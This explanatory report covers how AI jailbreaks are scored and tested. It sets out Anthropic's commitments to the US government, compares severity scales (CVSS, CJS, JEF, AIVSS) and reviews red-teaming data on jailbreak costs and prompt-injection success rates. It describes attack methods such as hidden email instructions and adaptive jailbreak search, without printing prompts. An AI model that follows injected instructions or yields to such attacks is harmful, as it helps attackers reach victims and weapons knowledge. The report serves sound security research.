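When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the government. It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the agencies can test both before a broad release. It will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for independent testing. It will assign staff and computing power to joint research. And it will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

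Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

Some of these commitments extend work Anthropic was already doing, including nearly two years of testing with government partners. Earlier access could make another surprise less likely, but it would not rule one out. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials were told the release date several times and did not object. None of the commitments requires the government to explain its concerns or allow time for a repair, although Defense One (2026) reports that the open letter had asked for transparent enforcement with "appropriate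 time given to remediate".

CNAS proposed a more permanent arrangement on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. CAISI and the NSA would meet AI companies every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. They would also run a standing process for new jailbreaks, in which staff would receive each report, reproduce the attack and variations of it, test it on other companies' models, assess its severity, share the results within the government and decide what could safely be published.

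The government would then match its response to the risk. The developer might only need to patch a minor jailbreak. More serious ones could require wider changes to the safeguards, identity checks for users or, in the worst cases, an end to public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would reduce the danger even if the jailbreak still worked.

In June, this process could have provided the two missing pieces of evidence. Tests on other companies' models would have shown whether the results were unique to Fable 5, so no one would have had to rely on Anthropic's word. Variations of the attack would have helped show whether the bypass extended beyond Amazon's examples.

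The proposal sets no deadline for the assessment and does not say whether a model should stay available in the meantime, which was the main point of conflict on 12 June. The NSA might also not be a neutral judge if it was already pressing for controls before anyone reported the bypass. CNAS accepts that the process would only inform the government's decisions. Officials could still ignore the findings and send another letter. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the export control bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the government's voluntary route to release.

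## How is the severity of a jailbreak scored?

For about two decades, security teams have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The score helps them decide what to repair first and gives suppliers, customers and regulators a common measure of a flaw's severity. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the Fable 5 bypass was. Anthropic published a draft scale the following month.

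Developers need a way to rank jailbreaks because they cannot prevent them all. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

### How CVSS works

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), whose main number is the base score. In version 3.1, which is still widely used, this score combines exploitability, or how easy a flaw is to attack, with impact, or the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. An analyst rates the flaw on eight criteria, and the standard assigns a number to most of the ratings.

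EchoLeak, the flaw through which an unopened email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak a company's files, has a published score of 9.3. The ratings below fit the attack and produce that score, although a few other combinations would too.

| What the analyst rates | Rating that fits EchoLeak | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network: the attacker can be anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low: the attack needs no unusual conditions | 0.77 |
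| Privileges required | None: the attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None: the victim only has to use Copilot as usual | 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed: the damage reaches beyond the flawed component | Determines which formula applies |
| Confidentiality | High: the attacker can read sensitive files | 0.56 |
| Integrity | Low: the attacker has some influence over what Copilot does | 0.22 |
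| Availability | None: Copilot keeps running | 0 |

Exploitability is the product of the first four values and a constant:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

For impact, the analyst first combines the three kinds of damage:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.657

Because this formula multiplies the undamaged shares, a second kind of damage adds less than it would by itself. When the scope has changed, another formula converts the result into an impact score:

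7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

The base score is 1.08 times the sum of exploitability and impact, up to a maximum of 10:

1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) = 9.29

CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, which gives 9.3. Any score of 9.0 or more is "Critical". Version 4.0, published in 2023, calculates scores differently but still bases them on the same three kinds of damage.

### Why weapons instructions score zero

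Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot and gets reliable instructions for making a biological weapon. The attack works over the internet, has low complexity and requires no action by anyone else. It needs only an ordinary account, which lowers the value for privileges to 0.62. Exploitability is therefore about 2.8.

However, the user has not read anyone else's data, changed any records or interrupted the service, so all three kinds of damage are rated "None" and the combined value is 1 − (1 × 1 × 1), or zero. Under CVSS, a flaw with no impact has a base score of zero, however easy it is to exploit, so the weapons jailbreak scores 0.0.

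One could object that the jailbreak is a loss of integrity, since the chatbot has produced something its owner had forbidden. With no change of scope, a low integrity rating would give a score of 4.3 and a high rating would give 6.5, both of which CVSS classes as "Medium".

This stretches the term, because integrity in CVSS concerns whether people can trust information. The chatbot's weapons instructions may be accurate, and the records it draws on are unchanged. The instructions could also get the same score as a rude poem, since the integrity rating depends on how far the attacker has altered the system's information or behaviour, not on what someone might do with the output.

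Even 6.5 is well below EchoLeak's score, although the weapons instructions might contribute to many deaths. Zero is a reasonable score for the damage to the deployer's system, but it is misleading if a manager sorts reports by CVSS score and concludes that the lowest one can wait.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a draft that Anthropic is developing with other companies, instead starts from what a jailbreak gives an attacker. Its five levels are CJS-0 (None, or "Informational"), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

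An assessor gives the jailbreak points on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The model significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The user needs great skill and many attempts | A single prompt works on the first or second try |
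| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | The technique is widely known and available online |

Capability gain is another name for uplift, and breadth is Anthropic's measure of universality. A technique that helps with only one vulnerability gets zero for breadth. Ease of weaponization is scored as if the attacker already knows the technique, while discoverability covers how hard it is to learn about it. A jailbreak gets zero for discoverability if it took months of specialist work to find or if a trusted researcher has kept it confidential.

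Capability gain depends on how much the output would help someone who already knows about hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that requires a very skilled prompter might still produce attacks that impress professional hackers.

Anthropic's score for capability gain also depends on the quality of the answers. Suppose a jailbroken model lists a hundred possible flaws, of which three are real. If an attacker needs an expert to find those three, the attacker has gained less than the length of the list suggests, and Anthropic would lower the score.

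The assessor adds up the points and converts the total into a level. Adding makes sense if the scores are roughly logarithmic, as Anthropic suggests, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities they represent. A jailbreak that is several times more useful and works on several times more targets should then be many times more dangerous.

If a jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, its capability gain is zero, and Anthropic has the assessor stop there and rate it CJS-0 whatever its other properties. Without this rule, a plain sum could give the jailbreak a high total for being easy, broad and well known.

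Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. A narrow or unreliable jailbreak might reveal one new, critical flaw in widely used software. The developer might have no quick way to block the technique. Or the jailbreak might be much more dangerous when combined with another.

This rule partly protects against commercial pressure, since a company that calculates "High" cannot lower the rating to "Medium" on the grounds that the product is important. It does not stop the company from scoring the individual axes too low.

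### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in log4j, a component that many programs use to record events. According to *Log4shell*, a paper from the NDSS security symposium, someone discovered in December 2021 that specially written text could make log4j contact an outside server and run code from it.

In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw is valuable in December 2021 but adds nothing today, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw. On the CJS scale, capability gain is now zero, so the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

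The 2021 case also shows why assessors need to be able to raise a score. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, even though that one discovery could endanger a large part of the internet.

Log4Shell still has the CVSS base score of 10.0 it received in 2021. The base score describes properties of the flaw that should stay the same over time and across organizations. CVSS has optional adjustments for factors such as whether attack code is circulating, whether a fix exists and how important the affected system is to its owner. None of these adjustments depends on whether an attacker could cause the same damage another way.

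The difference arises because a software flaw endangers the system it is in, so an analyst can judge it by examining that system. A jailbreak endangers people outside the system, and an attacker may be able to harm them without the jailbroken model. To judge the jailbreak's severity, an assessor has to know what other tools are available at the time.

A CJS score can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change. It falls when a competitor releases a model that can do the same things, and it rises if someone posts the technique on a popular forum. Developers would have to reassess old jailbreaks regularly, especially ones they had not managed to block.

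### Three other scoring systems

CNAS's June proposal for handling jailbreaks includes four axes of its own. Universality is the range of requests the jailbreak unblocks, from a single prompt to many subjects. Depth is how long the jailbreak keeps working, from one exchange to a long task an agent carries out alone. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting information or behaviour is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

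Depth, or how much of a task a jailbreak keeps working for, is the most useful addition. A jailbreak that works for one answer may help an attacker with one step, while one that lasts throughout an agent's work could let the model plan and carry out an entire intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 took longer to extend to agent tasks than to find, so finding a jailbreak does not mean it will already work on those tasks. Anthropic's scale has no axis for depth, although a more capable attack would probably also score higher for capability gain or breadth.

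The CNAS proposal has no point system or formula, so it is harder to apply consistently, but assessors are also less likely to mistake a rough judgment for a measurement.

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, has a more mathematical system called the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF). 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* gives the original formula, which produces a score between 0 and 10:

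JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of tested vendors, models and subjects for which the technique works. For bounty submissions, five vendors are enough for full marks on the vendor term, and ten models are enough on the model term. Fidelity is how accurate and complete the successful answers are.

0DIN applied the formula to a jailbreak that the security company HiddenLayer had published. 0DIN tested 15 models from seven vendors on three subjects: making an illegal drug, making a nerve agent, and reproducing the first chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The jailbreak worked on nine of the models, which came from five of the vendors. It worked for the drug and the nerve agent but not for the novel. Its average fidelity was about 41%.

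That earned 2.5 points for vendors, 1.35 for models, 1.98 for subjects and 1.23 for fidelity, a total of 7.06.

The strength of this approach is that another researcher can repeat the tests and check the number. It also measures transferability, which Anthropic and CNAS leave out of their axes. Transferability shows how many companies may need to respond.

Its weakness is that every subject counts equally. Under the original formula, a technique that got a perfect copy of the novel's first chapter from every model, but failed on the other two subjects, would score about 8. One that got perfect nerve agent instructions from a single model, and nothing else, would score less than 5, even though it is plainly the greater danger to the public.

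Another of 0DIN's tests concerns Chinese models that avoid discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. A jailbreak succeeds if it gets one of them to state the facts, although many people would consider that a public benefit. JEF mainly measures how well a technique defeats restrictions, whatever their purpose. Thal (2026) reports in *JEF Framework Expansion* that 0DIN has since extended JEF to seven scoring attributes, which cover subjects such as biological threats and genetic manipulation.

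OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is closer to CVSS. It covers AI vulnerabilities in general, including data poisoning and misbehaving agents, but focuses first on the security risks of agents. AIVSS had reached version 0.8 by July 2026, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the NSA.

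AIVSS suits questions about a particular application better. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is a very different problem in a customer service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's live computer systems. None of Anthropic's four axes directly measures what the jailbroken model is connected to. A deployer needs that information, but a government official worried about weapons instructions may not, because a chatbot could give those instructions without access to any other system.

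The table compares the factors that Anthropic, CNAS and 0DIN use. The match between them is only approximate.

| What makes a jailbreak worse | Anthropic | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds more to what attackers can already do | Capability gain | Unlocks | Not measured directly |
| It works for more kinds of request | Breadth | Universality | Share of subjects |
| It takes less skill to use | Ease of weaponization | Partly diffusion | Not measured |
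| More people can find it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Not measured |
| It works for longer tasks | No separate axis | Depth | Not measured |
| It works on more companies' models | No separate axis | No separate axis | Share of vendors and models |

### Severity and likelihood

Security teams have learned that severity scores are a poor guide to what attackers will do. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. In a recent directive, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision procedure that accounts for other facts, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

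Another system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. It relies on a lot of data about real attacks.

Ease of weaponization and discoverability are meant to account for likelihood in the CJS scale, since attackers are more likely to use a jailbreak that is simple and well known. Both, however, are judgments about what attackers could do. Evidence of actual use would be more informative, but much of it is in developers' private logs. If developers shared even rough counts of malicious attempts, researchers could test whether jailbreaks with high scores cause more harm.

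### Can developers grade themselves?

Developers have an interest in how jailbreaks of their own models are scored. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the non-profit FAR.AI, have both reported jailbreaks to developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they object that developers score these reports themselves, often using criteria that outsiders cannot see. One company may consider a flaw extremely serious while another has little interest in it. Companies also like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to understate any jailbreak that succeeded.

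A published scale partly addresses this objection, because researchers who know the criteria can at least argue about whether a company applied them correctly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's initiative.

Software companies often rate the flaws in their own products too. But a CVSS score normally comes with the judgments used to calculate it, so an outside expert can recalculate the score and dispute a judgment, such as whether the attack required a user to click something. A jailbreak score is harder to check because the expert would need the attack and the model's answers, and publishing those might help criminals.

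The capability gain score leaves the most room for bias. If an assessor at the company sets it to zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other properties. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could produce the same results as the June 2026 bypass. If its tests were right and the bypass could unlock nothing more, the bypass would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. Officials who feared that it could unlock much more would have given it a higher score for capability gain and possibly for breadth.

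Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that researchers should be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. In the longer term, they want a third party to do the grading. Resilient Cyber also wants an independent body to take over the scale, and suggests OWASP. CNAS would give the job to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and the NSA.

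Each alternative has problems. FAR.AI tests models for developers, so it and similar organizations could gain work from independent grading. AI companies contribute to OWASP, and the NSA has its own reasons to want access to hacking tools. Developers also know things that outsiders don't, such as how often people have tried a technique and whether a classifier caught it. The best arrangement is probably for the developer to propose a score and for someone with access to the evidence to check it, at least when the proposed score is zero or the stakes are high.

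### Which tools count as already available?

Capability gain also depends on which tools assessors count as the baseline. Anthropic's draft mentions scanners, public attack software and "comparable publicly deployed resources". Assessors could still disagree about whether other AI models count, particularly ones that will help only after someone has jailbroken them.

Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools can understate its danger when other models have also been jailbroken. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Suppose an attacker could use it to get the same help as from a newly jailbroken Claude model. If assessors count the jailbroken GPT-5.5 as an existing tool, the Claude jailbreak adds little and may score zero. OpenAI could then make the same argument about the GPT-5.5 jailbreak by citing the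 Claude one, so both could be rated harmless even though both are dangerous.

Assessors could avoid this circularity by including in the baseline only what other models do with their safeguards working. But that would overstate the gain if criminals already have a reliable jailbreak for another model. A fair assessment might report the gain both with and without other jailbroken models in the baseline.

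The draft also uses a moving baseline, unlike the fixed ones in the frontier safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A moving baseline suits decisions about which jailbreak to fix this week, but it means CJS scores can't show how much AI has helped attackers in total over several years.

Anthropic gives its highest capability scores to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or significantly speed up experts. A jailbreak that taught thousands of beginners to carry out ordinary attacks might score lower on capability, although the combined damage could be considerable. Points for breadth and ease of use might make up for this, but only if assessors don't treat the help as already available because an expert could get it elsewhere.

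### Jailbreaks beyond hacking

Anthropic's scale, CJS, covers only misuse for cyberattacks, so it doesn't apply to the weapons instructions that score zero under CVSS. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call on developers to create similar scales for other catastrophic risks.

Some of the scale would carry over easily to biological weapons. Anthropic observes that a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack, and making a biological weapon takes many steps. Ease of use and discoverability would mean much the same as they do for hacking.

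Capability gain would be harder to measure for weapons instructions than for software flaws. A tester can run a weaker model on the same code and check within hours whether it finds the flaw. Nobody can safely test weapons instructions by following them, so specialists would have to judge whether the instructions were correct and whether a novice could get equivalent help from books, websites or another model.

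The Log4Shell example also fits software better than biology. Once a software flaw is public, defenders can repair it, so the danger usually shrinks as the jailbreak's added value disappears. If instructions for a weapon become public, a jailbreak also stops adding value, but the weapon is just as deadly and more people can make it. A score of zero would then mean only that the jailbreak had not increased the danger.

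Anthropic still described its scale as an "early draft" on its page in late November 2026. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed another rating system, in the style of CVSS. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its system grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. If the members adopt it, researchers might no longer get incompatible ratings from different companies, although the companies could still be grading their own models.

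## How does testing differ between the two framings?

A severity score describes a jailbreak that somebody has already found. Companies also want to know in advance how well a system would resist attacks, so they have people or software attack it, a practice called red-teaming.

In the misuse framing, testers mainly ask how much time or money a determined attacker needs to find one jailbreak that works repeatedly. In the application-security framing, they ask how often an attack on a particular system succeeds and what the attacker can then access. Tests in both framings often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but a rate that is reassuring in one framing can be alarming in the other.

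### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose 1% of attempts to jailbreak a chatbot succeed, and one user who wants dangerous instructions tries 200 times. If the attempts are independent, like rolls of a die, each has a 99% chance of failing. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

The user will therefore probably succeed. Even if the success rate were cut to 0.1%, someone willing to try 2,000 times would have almost the same chance as before.

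Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email and sends it to a million people who use the same AI assistant. If the attack works 1% of the time, the expected number of victims is 10,000. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would spare about 9,000 of them, though the attack would still work on about 1,000.

A deployer can estimate its losses by multiplying the number of attacks by the success rate and the average damage per success. It might accept a 1% success rate for an assistant that can only read a calendar, but not for one that can pay invoices. For weapons instructions, the average matters much less than the first success, especially if the attacker can reuse the method for the next question.

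### Why attempts are not like rolls of a die

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Gray Swan, a company that red-teams AI systems, tested an older Anthropic model. A strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

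The likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. An attacker who has failed 50 times in a well-defended situation will probably keep failing. Testers therefore need to measure the success rate over repeated attempts directly, because calculating it from the one-attempt rate can overstate it.

Attackers also differ in skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a public contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts broke a model's safeguards. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, but only 1,179 people succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others surely gave up early, but the results suggest that the average success rate describes neither a beginner nor an expert.

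Account bans change the calculation in the defender's favour. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, as before, and the company closes the account after 5% of failed attempts. The user's chance of succeeding before losing the account is:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.17

The bans reduce the user's chance of succeeding at least once from 87% to 17%, however patient the user is. But using ten accounts that the company can't link would raise it back to about 84%. The jailbreak's success rate per attempt is 1% throughout, so a test that reports only that rate would miss the effect of the bans.

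Reusing a jailbreak helps attackers. If one person spends $14,000 finding a universal jailbreak and a thousand people copy it, the cost is $14 each. The people who copy it also don't need 200 attempts, so monitoring software has fewer failed attempts to detect.

Attackers sometimes don't need to search for a new jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested, including chemical and biological weapons.

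The million inboxes are not independent either, because they all use the same assistant. An email that works on one copy may well work on most of them. In an extreme case, one malicious email in a hundred works on every copy and the other 99 work on none. An attacker who picks an email at random still gets 10,000 victims on average, but the actual number is either a million or zero. An attacker who can first test emails on their own copy of the assistant will send only the one that works. An average over many test attacks can therefore badly understate the damage from the best one.

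### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) tried to estimate the cost of searching for jailbreaks. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500.

The team tested attacks on four leading models using 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To avoid the expense of running every attack on every request, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per subject. Attacks that worked on at least half of them were tried on 24 more, and those that passed that round were tried on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at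 least 75% of the requests in a subject.

| Model, as tested in July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Probably more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Probably more than $14,000, if one exists |

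The averages for Grok and Gemini are what the team spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For each subject, Timm and colleagues also estimated more carefully what an attacker would pay to find the first one. This estimate is roughly the price of a query, times the number of queries per candidate attack, times the number of candidates the attacker has to try.

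For example, suppose a query costs two cents and one candidate in 100 is universal. The attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, then tests the one in 20 that look promising on 95 more, because it takes about 103 tests in all to be confident that a method is reliable. That averages 8 + 95/20, or 12.75, queries per candidate, so 100 candidates take 1,275 queries and cost $25.50. Testing every candidate 103 times would cost $206.

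The full formula also adjusts for successful attacks that are near-copies of one another, since ten versions of one trick expose a model less than ten different tricks do. By this method, the estimated cost for Grok 4.5 ranged from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks, except for biological weapons, where it was more than $14,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, gives $24 for cyberattacks on the same model. The dollar amounts clearly depend on the method, but the four models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried.

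Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models, including the two weakest. The expert's attacks found ten on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, although the newer model was no better in the other subjects. This fits the view of Davies, at the UK AI Security Institute, that resistance comes from targeted investment. In Davies's figures, a model's resistance to attack was only weakly related to its general ability.

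A test in which every attack fails can still miss many jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 of all such attacks would. But FAR.AI's building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so up to 300,000 of those combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 figure is a minimum because it assumes that successful attacks are as common as the results allow.

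The price is also a minimum only for this kind of search, because Timm and colleagues left out the often more powerful attacks that adapt to a model's responses. They also assumed the attacker already had FAR.AI's software, which makes the search cheaper than it would be for most people. Their formula includes no cost for closed accounts, so a company that enforces its rules well could be harder to attack than the price suggests.

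The researchers used another AI model to judge whether each answer was harmful. Compared with human judgments on 600 examples, it missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2% of the failed attempts as successes, so the true numbers of jailbreaks may be higher. Nobody checked whether the weapons instructions were correct, so the test measures how often safeguards fail but not how much the answers would help an attacker.

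### Measuring resistance in hours

Human red-teamers usually report time instead of money. In a December 2025 talk, Davies compared two models released six months apart. The institute needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first, using a public attack it already knew, and more than seven hours for the second. For the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies called time a rough measure. The institute had still jailbroken every model it had tested.

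In January 2026, Anthropic reported a much longer test of classifiers it had developed to protect its models. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. This is strong evidence that one was difficult for those people to find, but weaker evidence about attackers with other skills. The attempts are also not independent, since people tend to vary the same few ideas.

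Two tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how much the attacker matters. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak within six hours, according to CNAS, while FAR.AI ran its 1,500 attacks and found none. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the tests, but the results are compatible even if it didn't, because FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance, while the institute's experts could learn from each failure. Even at $500 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000, much less than the $14,000 minimum that FAR.AI estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model.

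Any report of the price or hours needed to jailbreak a model should therefore describe the attacker. FAR.AI's price is most useful for spotting weak safeguards, because a model that fails against cheap, public methods will also fail against experts. FAR.AI describes the test as a minimum standard that does not certify any model as secure.

Much of the public data on the newest models consists of success rates. Gray Swan reports the chance that a jailbreak gets help with a weapon on the first attempt. That chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and 5.7% and 6.2% with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are useful for comparing models under the same attacks, but they don't show whether the successes came from one reusable method or from many that each worked once, or how long an expert would need to find a reusable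 one.

### How a model can be "breakable" without a universal jailbreak

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict FAR.AI's. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used software to attack three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults and copyright infringement to cyberattacks and child safety. An attack counted as a jailbreak if at least four of five other AI models classified the answer as harmful.

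In the two types of attack used against all three models, 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, 5.76% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against the newer Claude Fable 5.1. Franco concluded that even the best models remain "reliably breakable". FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for either Fable 5 or Opus 4.8.

The studies mostly differ in what they count as a success. Franco counts one harmful answer to one request, while FAR.AI requires a single method to work on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a subject. Franco's most effective software searched for a new attack for each request and succeeded on about 5% of the requests against Fable 5. At that rate, someone with 20 questions about making a weapon could expect about one answer, compared with 15 from a method that just met FAR.AI's standard.

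The two studies also cover different subjects. Franco's average combines categories where Fable 5 was weak, such as misinformation, with others where it was strong. In cybersecurity, the one broad subject the studies clearly share, only 0.28% of the same attempts against Fable 5 succeeded.

The studies agree where they used similar attacks. Franco tried almost 47,000 attacks that were fixed in advance, as FAR.AI's were, and only 17 worked against Fable 5. Most of Franco's successes came from software that revised its attack after each refusal, and these attacks usually succeeded within the first two steps. FAR.AI did not test that kind of attack. Franco's results therefore don't refute the finding of no universal jailbreak, but they show that this finding doesn't mean no jailbreak works.

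An organization worried about offensive or embarrassing answers can learn more from Franco's count, since each of those answers is a problem on its own. Someone assessing the risk of a biological weapon needs to know whether one method can supply most of the steps.

The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less certain than the one between the two older models because Franco used a different AI model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which might explain part of the increase. Even so, a customer can't assume that an update is harder to jailbreak. Fable 5.1 was much weaker than Fable 5 against a single persuasive request, but somewhat stronger on child safety when the software could keep revising its attack.

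Success rates can also fall because a model answers less often. Fable 5 returned a blank response to about 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the attempts that got an answer, the most effective software succeeded about 10% of the time against both models. A blank response still protects the public, but nobody would use a model that refused everything, even though it would get a perfect score. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, addresses this with a safety index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers.

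MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, measures how often a system gives acceptable answers normally and under known jailbreaks, and reports the difference as a "resilience gap". This distinguishes a system that jailbreaks have weakened from one that was already giving harmful answers without them.

### How often prompt injections succeed

Tests for deployers give the model a realistic job with tools and untrusted text. The tester hides an instruction in an email, web page or file and checks whether the agent follows it. Specialists often call this kind of attack agent hijacking.

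Many published figures come from system cards, the reports that developers release with new models. VentureBeat reports that results in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 vary greatly with the setting. The Decoder reports better results for Claude Opus 5, released in July.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
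| Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, without extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 on a general benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 on the same benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

The first four rows all concern Opus 4.6, so a single success rate for the model would be of little use to a deployer. A company that uses the model only for restricted coding jobs faces a different risk from one that lets it operate a computer through the screen. The safeguards in the graphical interface helped, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more than half the time.

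According to TechFeed, the general benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tools and graphical interfaces. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, the UK institute and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had become nearly perfect. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt. If attackers tried once on each of a million inboxes, that rate would still mean about 2,000 victims.

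Opus 5 did even better as a browser agent, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. The statistical reasoning about FAR.AI's zeros applies here too. If the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, up to about 2% of real scenarios could still be vulnerable. Real attackers would also look for the vulnerable scenarios instead of choosing at random.

The two newest Claude system cards report further progress. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the general benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, says the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card.

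OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol separate attacks by the user from attacks by an outsider. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, so the indirect attacks succeeded almost 300 times as often. These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's because the companies used different attacks and scenarios.

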